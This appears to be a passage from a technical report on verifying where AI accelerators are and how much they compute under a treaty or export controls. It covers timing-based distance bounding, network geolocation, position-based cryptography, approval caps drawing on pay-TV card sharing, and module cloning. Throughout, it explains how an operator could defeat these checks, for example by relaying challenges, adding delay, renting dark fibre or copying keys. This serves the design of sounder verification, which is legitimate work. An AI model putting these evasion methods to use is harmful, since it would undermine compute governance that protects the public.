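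Over 20 million rounds, honest answers took 185 microseconds on average and relayed ones took 264. Puddu's simulated attacker had a direct one-metre cable to the other machine, instant computation, and a network card with no delay of its own. Even with these advantages, the calculated chance of a relay passing was 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴, while an honest enclave would fail about twice in 100 million attempts. The figure for relays is far too small to confirm by experiment and depends on the statistical model used to calculate it.

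Nearly all of the 79-microsecond difference came from the network equipment and software that forwarded the messages, since the cable was only one metre long. If forwarding took no time, the cable could be almost 8 kilometres long and add the same delay. ProximiTEE therefore works well against an attacker who has to use ordinary networking, but less well against one who can build a faster link.

Puddu acknowledges that the prototype can't reliably detect a relay to another server in the same building over InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI data centres. InfiniBand can have delays as low as 7 microseconds, while the prototype's response times varied by 10 to 20 microseconds even without a relay. Puddu suggests using a faster device connected through PCIe, where delays can be as low as 1 microsecond. The enclave's computing time also varied with the server's workload, from the usual 6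 to 10 microseconds up to 20 when all the processor's cores were busy, as they may often be in an AI data centre.

After the first check, the device keeps sending challenges, about 83 a second. It pauses communication with the enclave if a single answer takes 205 microseconds or more, and cuts the connection if its recent record contains two such answers. Unplugging the device also ends the enclave's authorisation without involving a central authority, which would suit an enabling module. Puddu estimates that false alarms would interrupt an honest connection for about two minutes in ten years. The continuous checks use a tiny fraction of the USB connection's capacity.

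The assumptions about the attacker are less suitable for a treaty. Puddu assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the server, and explicitly excludes custom wiring that connects one device to several machines. An operator would use such wiring to switch a module electronically between accelerators. The timing check would not detect this, because each accelerator really would be close to the module while connected to it.

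Timing also does not stop an attacker who has stolen a processor's attestation key and uses it to imitate an enclave on the same server. For this case, the team designed a second procedure, in which the server starts from a minimal operating system stored on the device. Someone presses a button on the device to confirm that the start-up is real, and the device and enclave create a shared secret for later checks. An inspector would have to press the button, because the operator could press it while the server was running an imitation.

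### Timing a GPU's own computation

Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and ProximiTEE both need a secret key in the responding device, and many accelerators have no usable one. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) shows how timing can provide some assurance about a GPU without such a key. Its system runs on Nvidia's A100.

A protected program on the server's main processor sends the GPU a random challenge and some code. The GPU uses the challenge to calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every part of the code. The processor measures how long this takes. If an attacker has altered the code, the checksum will be wrong, or the extra steps needed to fake it will make the answer late.

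This works only if the GPU has no idle capacity that an attacker could use to cheat. The code occupies all 108 of the A100's processing units and uses all the available registers, the fastest memory on the chip. Reading from main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, so the code does other calculations during the wait. It also keeps changing some of its own instructions as it runs, so an attacker running an altered copy has to do extra work in every cycle. Once the GPU passes, it and the processor create a shared key for further communication.

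MITRE, an American research organisation, found in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* that similar timed checks can work over a network. Its system detected altered code on ordinary computers six network hops away, even when the attacker's code was only 1.7 percent slower on average. However, the system tested for altered software, not distance. A long enough computation makes a small slowdown measurable, but it also has more natural variation in timing, which can mask the delay a relay adds.

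SAGE avoids most of this problem by running the verifier's program on the same machine as the GPU and connecting them over PCIe, with a delay of about 500 nanoseconds. A treaty module could use SAGE to start a secure connection with an older accelerator. The module, or a trusted program close to it, would run the timed test and then use the new key for pairing.

SAGE identifies a type of GPU, not an individual one. Every A100 with the same settings should calculate the same checksum in about the same time, so the operator could connect the module to a neighbouring A100. Testing every accelerator simultaneously would help, because one A100 could not complete two full-speed tests at once. Correct and prompt answers to 10,000 tests would suggest that 10,000 A100s, or something equally fast, had stopped their other work, but the answers would not show which module was connected to which chip.

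Faster hardware would undermine even this count. SAGE assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed, and that the attacker has no faster GPU. An operator that replaced an A100 with a newer chip, or ran an A100 above its declared speed, might gain enough time to fake the checksum or forward the challenge. The assumption that the attacker has no faster GPU becomes less realistic with each new generation of Nvidia GPUs.

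SAGE also trusts Nvidia's driver and Intel's protection for the verifier's program. A data centre operator can replace the driver, and TEE.fail showed that an attacker with physical access can defeat Intel's protection. Writing code that leaves no spare capacity is also difficult, because Nvidia publishes little about the chip's internal instructions. Ivanov and colleagues say that precise control is very hard without the manufacturer's support, so this software method still depends on the manufacturer.

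### Fitting a timing check to a real accelerator

To match the precision of Drimer and Murdoch's circuit, an accelerator would need a fast response path that nothing else can delay. An ordinary PCIe message would be much less precise. If its 500-nanosecond delay varied by 20 percent, the variation could hide 10 metres of extra cable. A response from the accelerator's firmware would probably vary more, especially under heavy load. A small dedicated circuit on the accelerator, with its own wires to the module, would be best. For existing accelerators, the designer would have to measure the variation and accept a distance limit that might cover the whole hall.

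If some accelerators sit one metre from their modules and others three, a single delay limit that suits the farthest gives the nearest an extra 20 nanoseconds. The verifier could instead record the normal delay for each pair during the pairing visit. But the operator might add a hidden delay before the visit, remove it afterwards, and use the time this frees for a relay. Comparing results from identical servers would expose this unless the operator had slowed all of them.

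The module also needs its own clock, because an operator could slow a clock signal supplied by the server. At half speed, a limit of 1 microsecond would actually last 2 microseconds, enough for another 100 metres of cable.

Tight time limits will sometimes reject a module and accelerator that are close together, because heat, load or ageing parts can delay the answers. Repeating the test is reasonable, since none of these conditions can make a distant accelerator answer sooner than light allows. But each retry gives an operator who is guessing the answers another chance, so each test needs more rounds if more retries are allowed. The module should also report every failure, so that pairs that often need several attempts can be inspected.

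A late answer doesn't prove that the accelerator is far away, because whoever controls the machine can always add delay, though they cannot reduce it below the signal's travel time (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 2026). An operator could slow the answers from many accelerators that really are nearby until the verifier agreed to a looser limit, then relay answers from distant accelerators within that limit. The treaty should therefore require the operator to repair or replace devices that keep failing, and should not allow repeated failures to justify relaxing the test.

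Even an excellent timing check cannot tell neighbouring accelerators apart. Racks are about 0.6 metres wide, so a limit of 6 metres in either direction would cover about 20 racks in a single row. If each rack held 72 accelerators, more than 1,400 would be close enough to pass the check. Only a key unique to each pair of module and accelerator, or possibly a physical fingerprint of each chip, can show that the right accelerator responded.

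Timing also measures only the distance between the two devices. If the operator moves module 17 and accelerator 17 to a secret site together, they will pass every test there, so the verifier will need a separate check on which building they are in.

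## Checking from outside which site a module is in

To check which site a module is in, the verifier can send challenges from servers at known locations outside the data centre and time the module's answers. Each response time sets a maximum distance between the module and the server that sent the challenge.

The calculation is the same as for the local test. Over optical fibre, each millisecond of round-trip time allows about 100 kilometres of distance:

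`greatest distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds`

As in short-range distance bounding, the timed answer has to be quick. Waiting half a second for a TPM's signature would raise the distance limit to 50,000 kilometres, more than the circumference of the Earth. A treaty module should therefore immediately return a short code computed with a session key, and sign the record afterwards.

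### An example with three servers

Suppose server B is 600 kilometres due east of server A, and server C is 500 kilometres north of their midpoint. All three servers send challenges to module 17.

| Server | Round-trip time | Greatest distance to module 17 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 ms | 350 km |
| B | 3.6 ms | 360 km |
| C | 4.5 ms | 450 km |

On a map, each limit is a circle around its server. All three circles overlap in an area about 100 kilometres from west to east and 140 from north to south, so module 17 must be there. The declaration is false if it names a site outside this area. A declared site inside the area may be the true one, but the module could also be in any other building there.

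The circles are usually larger than they need to be, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. If messages between B and the module went through a distant exchange and took 5 milliseconds, B's circle would grow to 500 kilometres. The area inside all three circles would then measure about 240 kilometres in each direction.

Some real routes are much worse. Brass and Aarne, who proposed this method for AI chips in 2024, give examples in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500, passing through Stockholm twice. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, which gives an upper limit on distance of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the measurement can't rule out any location.

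### What an operator can do with delay

As in the local test, an operator can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal's travel time allows. Added delay enlarges the circles, but the module's true position stays inside them. A module 900 kilometres from server A needs at least 9 milliseconds to answer over fibre, so it can't appear to be 350 kilometres away.

A verifier should treat a slow answer as a failed check, even though a network fault may be the cause. Otherwise, an operator could hide a module anywhere by delaying its answers.

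This protection applies only if the verifier uses the times as upper limits on distance. Many location services instead estimate the most likely position from typical internet delays, and an operator can shift that estimate by delaying answers to some servers more than others. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delay moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

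Estimates can also be wrong when a connection is unusually fast. An operator could rent "dark fibre", an unused strand in an existing cable, and avoid the congestion and detours that the estimate assumes. IAPS puts the rent for a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland at roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. An upper limit still holds with dark fibre, because it already assumes a straight cable with no other delay.

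Radio and laser links, which are faster than fibre, could defeat a check that assumes fibre speeds. The verifier can allow for them by using 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. No operator could beat that limit, but the circles of possible locations would be larger. After trying the higher figure on real network times, IAPS expected that nearby chips might fail to prove their location more than half the time.

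### Catching smugglers and checking a treaty

Brass and Aarne designed their proposal for export controls, where a regulator mainly wants to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country. In their example, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip. If the company installs it in Tokyo, a message takes 4.665 milliseconds one way between the chip and a server in Osaka, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and can't be in China. If the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres away. This gives the regulator a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove the chip is in China.

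IAPS estimates that a few dozen servers could cover the world for this purpose, and that setting up and running the system for several years would cost less than $1 million. Chips from Nvidia and AMD already contain security processors that could probably do the signing after a firmware update.

A treaty verifier has a harder job, because it needs to know that module 17 is in a particular building, often deep inside the country it is inspecting. Servers in neighbouring countries may be too far away to give a useful limit on the module's location. Servers near the site would be in the inspected country, whose government could break into them and make them report false times. In one study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift the estimated position by about 700 kilometres.

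Upper limits on response time make this problem more manageable. If the verifier requires a fast answer to one nearby server it trusts, a distant module will fail however many other servers the operator has captured. Both sides could inspect and seal that server together. The verifier would still have to protect it, because a captured server could report a fast answer it never received.

### A test with 169 probes

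*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a study from June 2026, tested delay-based location on rented GPUs. To locate a server containing an Nvidia B200, it used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions. Of the 169 devices that got a response, one reported a time too short to be possible from its registered position, so the researchers discarded it. The other 168 placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the server was at most 79 kilometres away from it.

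A nearby measuring device made a large difference. For an older V100 GPU, the tightest limit was 298 kilometres, and the measurements placed the server within 270 kilometres of its declared site. In a weaker test, a rented server said to be in Sofia timed its own connections to 30 known points. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the check could not rule out Reykjavik.

The decoys listed for the Sofia test were major cities such as Tokyo, Sydney and New York, so rejecting most of them was fairly easy. An operator hiding accelerators would more likely choose a warehouse 50 kilometres away.

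The study assumed that the company running the rented server was the adversary and might substitute another GPU, move a customer's work, lie about the location or replay evidence from another machine. A treaty operator would be in a similar position, but the measurements came from ordinary rentals, not from a host that was trying to cheat. The study also acknowledges that a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

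The researchers recognised that a host could relay challenges, and argued that using a timing fingerprint of the GPU instead of a secret key would prevent this. But the 169 devices timed replies from the server's network port, not from the GPU. The software recorded the fingerprint separately and combined the two results in one certificate. An operator could therefore leave an ordinary server at the declared site to answer the network probes and forward the GPU test to a machine elsewhere. In a treaty scheme, the module itself should send the timed reply.

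### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that checks where its GPUs are. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it described it as optional and said that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and its records feed audits by the US Commerce Department.

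The customer installs a program on each server that sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Every day, or on request, the service checks signed measurements from the GPUs to confirm that their firmware is genuine. According to Nvidia, these checks work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, is monitored without them.

The software locates a GPU by measuring the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system combines these delays with readings from the server.

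This may be enough to find out whether a cloud company has sent its GPUs to the wrong country. It would be weak evidence under a treaty, because the program runs on a server that the operator controls and a single American company judges the results. If Nvidia estimates the most likely location instead of setting an upper limit on the distance, an operator could also mislead it by adding delay.

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, could make some form of location check a legal requirement for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the act became law to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Timed network checks are one permitted mechanism, but the department could choose periodic inspections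 instead. Rehman objects that an operator could prepare for inspections if they were not random.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

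By early December 2026, the act was close to passing but was not yet law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that his approval was the last one needed before congressional leaders could include the bills, and that they might release the text within days. If passed, the act would only create a system for tracking American exports, and would not let China check American data centres.

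### What a correct location leaves open

These checks locate whatever device holds the module's key. If the operator leaves module 17 at the declared site and moves accelerator 17 to another city, the module will still pass, so the verifier also needs the local timing test and the pairing check to tie the accelerator to the module.

Outside timing is also far too coarse to detect a relay within a site. Forwarding a challenge to a nearby rack adds a microsecond or less, which the normal variation in internet delay would hide. Even the 0.79-millisecond measurement for the B200 could only place the server within a circle 158 kilometres across, which could contain both a declared data centre and a secret one.

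A sealed server inside the declared building would give a tighter limit on how far away a module could be, especially if it connected to the modules through little network equipment. If it could measure round trips to within 10 microseconds, the uncertainty would fall to about 1 kilometre of cable. That would be enough to detect a module's move to another city, but not to the next hall.

### Why timing fails if the attackers have every secret

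*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky, 2009) proves that no protocol using only ordinary messages and timing can establish a device's position without relying on a secret key, however many servers take part. If several devices work together and know everything the honest device would know, they can answer correctly and on time even though none of them is at the claimed position.

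In a simplified example, verifier V1 is at kilometre 0 on a straight line and verifier V2 is at kilometre 1,000. The module's claimed position is kilometre 500, halfway between them. Signals travel at 200 kilometres per millisecond, and computing is assumed to take no time.

1. At time zero, each verifier sends half of a challenge. An honest module would receive both halves after 2.5 milliseconds, combine them and reply. Both verifiers would get the answer at 5 milliseconds.
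2. The operator instead puts one device at kilometre 400 and another at kilometre 600. After 2 milliseconds, each intercepts the half coming from the verifier nearer to it. It keeps a copy and forwards the half to its partner.
3. The forwarded halves cross the 200 kilometres between the devices and arrive at 3 milliseconds. Both devices now have the whole challenge and all the secrets, so both can compute the right answer.
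4. Each device replies to the verifier nearer to it, 400 kilometres away. The answers arrive at exactly 5 milliseconds.

The verifiers cannot expose the attack by setting a stricter deadline, because the answers arrive on time. Repeating the exchange doesn't help either. In three dimensions, the same attack works with one dishonest device for each verifier.

The proof assumes that the devices can copy and forward every message, that their signals travel as fast as the verifiers', that they compute as quickly as the honest module, and that nobody visits kilometre 500 to check. The most important assumption for a treaty is that both devices have all the secrets. If only the device at kilometre 400 has the module's key, it can answer V1 on time, but its answer will reach V2 at 6 milliseconds, a millisecond late.

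A timing check is therefore only as reliable as the protection of the module's key, and adding servers does not help if the operator has copied that key. A data centre operator with a clone could put it at the declared site, which the operator controls, and take the original module away, without needing the two-device trick.

### Large bursts of data and quantum messages

Chandran and colleagues also showed that their result does not hold if attackers can keep only part of a very large message. One verifier sends a burst of random data, and the other sends instructions for picking out and combining a few parts of it. The two arrive together at the claimed position, so an honest module can compute the answer without storing the whole burst. A dishonest device nearer the first verifier receives the data before the instructions, so it has to store or forward nearly all of it.

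This assumption is unreliable in data centres. In the example above, the device at kilometre 400 has to hold the data for 1 millisecond. Even if the burst arrived at 900 gigabytes a second, the speed of an H100's private links, the device would have to store only 0.9 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. It would also be hard for a distant verifier to send data that fast and for the module to read it.

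Quantum messages are another way to prevent copying, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. One verifier might send a single photon and the other instructions for measuring it. A device that intercepts the photon can keep it or forward it, but not both, so the attack along the line fails at step 2.

*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2014) showed that attackers can defeat any such scheme if their devices already share enough entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked even at a distance. Researchers are therefore trying to design schemes that would take more entanglement to attack than anyone could supply. Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman (2022) described a protocol in which the honest device handles a single quantum bit, while attackers need more quantum resources as the accompanying ordinary messages get longer.

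Experiments are at an early stage. Kanneworff, Poortvliet and colleagues reported first laboratory results with single photons in 2025. Distance is a serious obstacle, because ordinary optical fibre absorbs about half the photons every 15 kilometres. Over the 500 kilometres in the example, only about one in ten billion would arrive. A treaty module would also need a photon detector and a dedicated optical line to at least one verifier, so for now a designer would do better to focus on protecting the module's key.

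## Limiting how much one module can approve

If an accelerator has no usable secret, an operator can forward another module's approvals to it, and no timing or location check will reliably stop this inside one building. A designer can accept this forwarding and limit how much computation each module may approve. In the earlier sharing formula, one module could serve thousands of accelerators because only its speed limited it. With a cap, the number of accelerators it can serve depends on how much work it may approve.

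### Card sharing in pay television

Pay-television companies have faced this problem for decades. They broadcast the same scrambled signal to everyone, and each subscriber's smart card decrypts a series of short-lived keys called control words. The receiver needs a new control word every few seconds to unscramble the picture, so the card works like an enabling module. In card sharing, someone pays for one card and sends its control words over a network to receivers that have no valid card.

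Kuhn's 1997 talk *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* described the weakness in VideoCrypt, an early pay-TV system. Every card tuned to a channel produced the same 60-bit control word, which changed every 2.5 seconds, so sharing it took only 24 bits a second. Kuhn called live sharing an old proposal that nobody had carried out, but a delayed version was already common. A cardholder published the control words for a programme on a web page, and viewers who had taped the scrambled broadcast used them to unscramble it. Rambus' *Robust security against control word sharing* (2015) dates live sharing to about 1990, first over computer modems and then on a large scale over the internet.

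Changing the keys worked better against imitation cards than against shared ones. DISH Network, an American satellite company, changed its decryption keys to disrupt receivers whose software imitated its cards, and the pirates had to keep updating that software. The pirates then switched to servers connected to genuine, paid-for cards. According to DISH's evidence in *DISH Network, L.L.C. v. Sonicview USA, Inc.* (2012), a ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of California, sharing still worked after DISH introduced a new generation of card security. A genuine card decrypts every new control word. Sonicview had distributed at least 17,500 network adapters, which came with codes for reaching a sharing server.

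*Inhibiting Card Sharing Attacks* (Tunstall, Markantonakis and Mayes, 2006) proposed making card sharing require more bandwidth than a standard internet connection offered. Home connections are much faster now, and the defence would be useless for a treaty because a data centre's internal network could carry the traffic.

Limiting a card's requests does not limit how many viewers share it, because a card that serves 10,000 viewers of one channel receives no more requests than a card that serves one. A limit could catch a card that decodes many channels at once, but the servers in the DISH case spread the work over several cards. Sat and PC Guy's *The fight against smart card piracy* (2010) reports that Viaccess, a supplier of card systems, added a detection feature in response to sharing. There is little public evidence of how well such measures worked. EUIPO's *Illegal IPTV in the European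 Union* (2019) describes a Danish service, Cardpro, that offered 102 satellite channels through card sharing until two people who helped run it were convicted in 2017. Even with a limit of one channel per card, such a service would have needed only 102 subscriptions, however many customers it had.

Pairing the card with its receiver was the strongest technical defence. The card's side encrypts each control word for the chip in its own receiver, so a pirate who taps the connection between them learns nothing useful. *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems* (Roelse, 2013) describes a version that also makes it impractical to feed a stolen control word into another genuine chip. Each chip has a private key that no central office keeps. If thieves stole all the central keys, the company could issue new ones without replacing any receivers, whereas under earlier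 protocols it would have had to replace them all.

Pairing still depends on the receiver's chip. Security Explorations, a security research company, extracted control words from two models of receiver chip and the pairing key from one of them. Rambus described attacks of this kind as a new phase of piracy. Nagra (2016), by contrast, wrote that smart-card systems had evolved to combat sharing effectively and that some newer products closed the gap completely. Both companies sell protection for pay television, so neither is neutral.

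The consultancy Farncombe traced the problem to the way broadcasters used their common scrambling system. A control word is worth sharing if it works in every receiver. Broadcasters had little choice, because many receivers cannot send messages back and, as Roelse explains, there is too little capacity to send each receiver a unique message for every control word. A data centre has neither constraint, so each accelerator can request an approval that works only on that accelerator, and the issuer can count the approvals.

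### Four ways to limit approvals

| Limit | Who enforces it | What the device or verifier must remember | After a power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum interval between approvals | The module | The time since its last approval | The module waits a full interval before approving anything |
| Counter that only rises | The accelerator | The last number it accepted, in permanent memory | The accelerator continues from the stored number |
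| Approvals that expire after a set amount of work | The accelerator | How much work it may still do | The allowance falls to zero and the accelerator needs a new approval |
| Challenges to all modules at the same moment | The verifier | The list of modules and the deadline | The verifier tests the whole site again |

A minimum interval is the easiest to add, because the module can enforce it alone. It leaves a sharing factor of

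`N = time an approval lasts / minimum interval`

If approvals last a day and the module waits one minute between them, it can serve 1,440 accelerators. A one-day wait would limit it to one accelerator, but a legitimate accelerator that restarted an hour after its approval would then have to wait 23 hours for another. The module must also wait the full interval after a power failure, because the operator could otherwise skip the wait by switching the module off and on. With this rule, the module needs no battery-powered clock, only a timer that the operator cannot speed up.

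Petrie uses a much shorter interval to slow down guessing. One of his proposed circuits uses no cryptography and shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer. Each licence reveals 50 of them, so after about 100 licences over five years an attacker might know half. Guessing the unknown bits in the next licence would then take about 2²⁵ attempts. With a one-second delay for each attempt, this would take roughly a year.

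With a rising counter, each approval has a higher number than the last. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the accelerator reject any number lower than the latest one it has used. It must also reject an equal number, or the latest approval would work repeatedly. The counter doesn't stop a second accelerator from using the same approval, because each accelerator records only the numbers it has used itself. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also put the accelerator's identity number in the approval.

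Petrie suggests storing the counter in antifuses, tiny circuit elements that a high voltage changes permanently. About 2,000 would be enough for daily licences over five years, but approvals every 15 minutes would use about 175,000. The high voltage comes from outside the circuit, and an attacker might be able to disable it. The accelerator should therefore confirm that the counter has increased before it accepts an approval. AMD's processors lacked a similar check in the flash-memory attack described earlier.

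Approvals that expire after a set amount of work require a meter in the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues list several things it could count, including arithmetic operations, clock cycles, energy and data sent to memory. Counting more than one would make tampering harder to hide. The remaining allowance can be stored in ordinary memory, because if a power failure erases it, an honest operator loses only a little work and a dishonest one gains nothing.

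O'Gara and colleagues also mention letting an accelerator run at reduced speed when it has no valid licence. That would reduce the effect of a power failure, but at a tenth of normal speed, 10,000 unlicensed accelerators would still provide as much computing power as 1,000 running at full speed.

Challenging all the modules at once lets the verifier count them, and adding a calculation that fills the whole chip, like SAGE's, lets it count accelerators too. The operator might exploit a power failure by claiming that half the site is offline, answering for the other half, and later using the same accelerators to answer for the rest. It would then need only half as many accelerators, so the verifier should test the whole site again once power returns.

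Enabling modules allow a similar check if every approval expires at the same moment. With the delays in the earlier examples and a two-second renewal window, one module could renew only one accelerator. The accelerators would need clocks that the operator cannot change, because approvals that expire after a set amount of work would run out at different times. An accelerator that restarted between renewals would need an extra approval. The module would have to limit these extra approvals, or the operator could fake restarts to spread the renewals out again.

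### A cap of one accelerator's work plus 10 percent

Suppose each approval covers 15 minutes of work at full speed, and a module may approve 1.1 accelerator-days of work each day, which is all the work one accelerator can do in a day plus 10 percent for restarts. The daily limit is therefore 105 approvals, rounded down. A restart wastes at most one approval, so the extra 10 percent covers at least eight restarts a day.

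The module enforces this cap, so its running total has to survive a power failure. It should record each approval before sending it. Otherwise, an operator could cut the power between the two steps and get an approval that the module had no record of. When the module records first, an honest operator loses 15 minutes of work if the power fails before the approval is sent.

One module can keep only one accelerator running full time, so the sharing factor is one. But ten modules can pool their spare approvals to run an eleventh accelerator. At a site with 10,000 modules, pooling would support 1,000 extra accelerators, as many as the operator diverted in the earlier 90-day example. The operator would have to forward approvals but would not have to move any modules.

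Before rounding, the sharing factor is

`N = work the module may approve / work each accelerator does`

| Situation | Module's daily cap | Work per accelerator | Accelerators per module | Extra accelerators for 10,000 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every accelerator runs at full speed all day | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1,000 |
| Accelerators are idle half the time | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 12,000 |
| Margin of 50 percent instead of 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5,000 |
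| Cap set for a chip three times as fast | 3.3 | 1 | 3.3 | 23,000 |
| All three problems together | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 80,000 |

Even busy accelerators can leave much of the cap unused. The earlier example assumed that an H100 does useful work at about 40 percent of its rated speed. If the cap allows for the rated speed and the meter counts only useful operations, one module can serve 2.75 accelerators that are all training continuously.

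Counting clock cycles avoids this, because a cycle uses up the allowance whether or not the chip does much in it. O'Gara and colleagues cite Petrie's argument that cycles are relatively easy to track and carry a lower risk of tampering. However, a newer chip usually does more per cycle, so an operator who replaced an old accelerator with a new one could do more work under the same cap. Counting operations would prevent that. A careful designer would meter both and stop the accelerator when it reached either limit.

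The cap also has to match the accelerator model. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A single cap for all models could therefore become badly outdated within a few years. The verifier should set each module's cap from the register and change it when the operator replaces the accelerator.

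A 10 percent margin is probably more than most sites need. With a weekly cap, a 1 percent margin would give each accelerator an extra 100 minutes, enough for six restarts. Pooling would then support only 100 extra accelerators at the site. The drawback is that a module could use its whole weekly allowance on seven accelerators in one day. The total work would be the same, but the operator could finish a short project sooner. A daily limit of, say, 1.5 accelerator-days would restrict this.

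### Why a cap on messages is weaker

If every approval covers the same amount of work on one accelerator, counting approvals is the same as counting work. Otherwise, a cap on approvals can allow far more computation than the designer intended. Pay television is the extreme example, because one control word could unlock any number of receivers.

Allowing for restarts can let one module approve extra accelerators. Suppose each approval lasts a day and the accelerator loses it when it restarts. To allow for five restarts a day, the module must be able to send six approvals, which an operator whose accelerators never restart could use to run six accelerators. If approvals last 15 minutes and there is also a cap on work, five restarts waste at most 75 minutes, so a margin of about 5 percent is enough.

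A cap on messages can also be too strict for honest operators. Splitting a day's work into smaller approvals makes restarts less wasteful but requires more messages, even though the accelerator does no more work. The designer should count the work and let the number of messages vary.

### Approvals tied to a number made inside the accelerator

All these caps are easier to enforce if each approval works on only one accelerator. Petrie's off-switch design does this with the small licensed circuits mentioned earlier, which he calls security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work. It operates as follows:

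1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a random nonce.
2. The operator sends the nonce to an authoriser, which signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the circuit. If the licence is valid for its current nonce, it increases the allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip from working until another licence arrives.

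The operator can forward the nonce and the licence through any number of machines, but the licence will not work on a second accelerator, because each accelerator generates its own nonce. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one from an earlier licence at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after trillions of licences. An operator running 17 accelerators therefore needs licences for all 17, and forwarding gains nothing if the authoriser counts correctly.

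Counting correctly is difficult because a random nonce does not show which accelerator produced it, and in Petrie's main design the chip has no secret key to prove its identity. If an operator registers 10,000 accelerators and switches off 1,000 of them, it can send the authoriser nonces from 1,000 hidden accelerators instead, and the authoriser would still see the expected number of requests. The operator could also falsely report restarts, since each one gives it a reason to request another set of licences.

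Petrie's alternative to random numbers would help with this. The block builds its nonce from a permanent identity number and a stored licence counter, and the authoriser can refuse any identity that is not on the register, so a hidden accelerator cannot use a licence issued for a registered one. However, the block needs permanent memory, with the weaknesses of antifuses described above. Petrie suggests putting several kinds of block in each chip, so a designer could use both methods.

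The authoriser should also limit how much allowance an accelerator can save up. If an accelerator could receive 1.1 days' worth of licences every day but worked only half the time, it would save 0.6 days' worth each day. After 90 days, it could run for 54 days without further approval, as long as nobody turned off the power. This would greatly help an operator preparing to break the treaty openly. A maximum balance of a few days would still cover the network failures that Petrie wants licences to allow for.

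After a blackout, the authoriser would have to sign 10 million licences to restart a whole site of 10,000 accelerators with 1,000 blocks each. If each licence took a hundredth of a second to sign, one signing device would need almost 28 hours, while 100 devices working in parallel would need about 17 minutes. If each accelerator had its own module to sign its licences, the whole site could be running again in ten seconds. Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, or about 100 megabytes for the whole site. That is a small amount of data, but he notes that operators of isolated data centres may worry about secrets leaking out with it.

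This design sits inside the accelerator, so an external module could issue the licences but could not replace the blocks, which the maker would have to include in a new chip. For existing accelerators, Petrie and Aarne suggest a firmware update that makes the chip require regular authorisation. The authoriser could renew it only after auditors had received evidence that the accelerator had followed the rules, which would combine the functions of a reporting module and an enabling module. Firmware would be much quicker to introduce, but Petrie and Aarne warn that it does not fully resist physical attacks. An operator who bypassed the firmware's check would no longer need approvals.

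## Making clones costly and detecting them

A cap on approvals works only if each module has no copies. Ten copies of a module can approve ten times as much work as one, because each keeps its own running total. Cloning also defeats reporting modules, because an operator who holds a module's private key can sign any report as that module.

An operator can get copies by extracting the secrets from a finished module or by obtaining duplicates from whoever made the module or loaded its keys. Extraction takes equipment and time with each module. A duplicate from the factory costs almost nothing, leaves no mark on the original, and can be available for every module in a production run.

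### Duplicates from the factory

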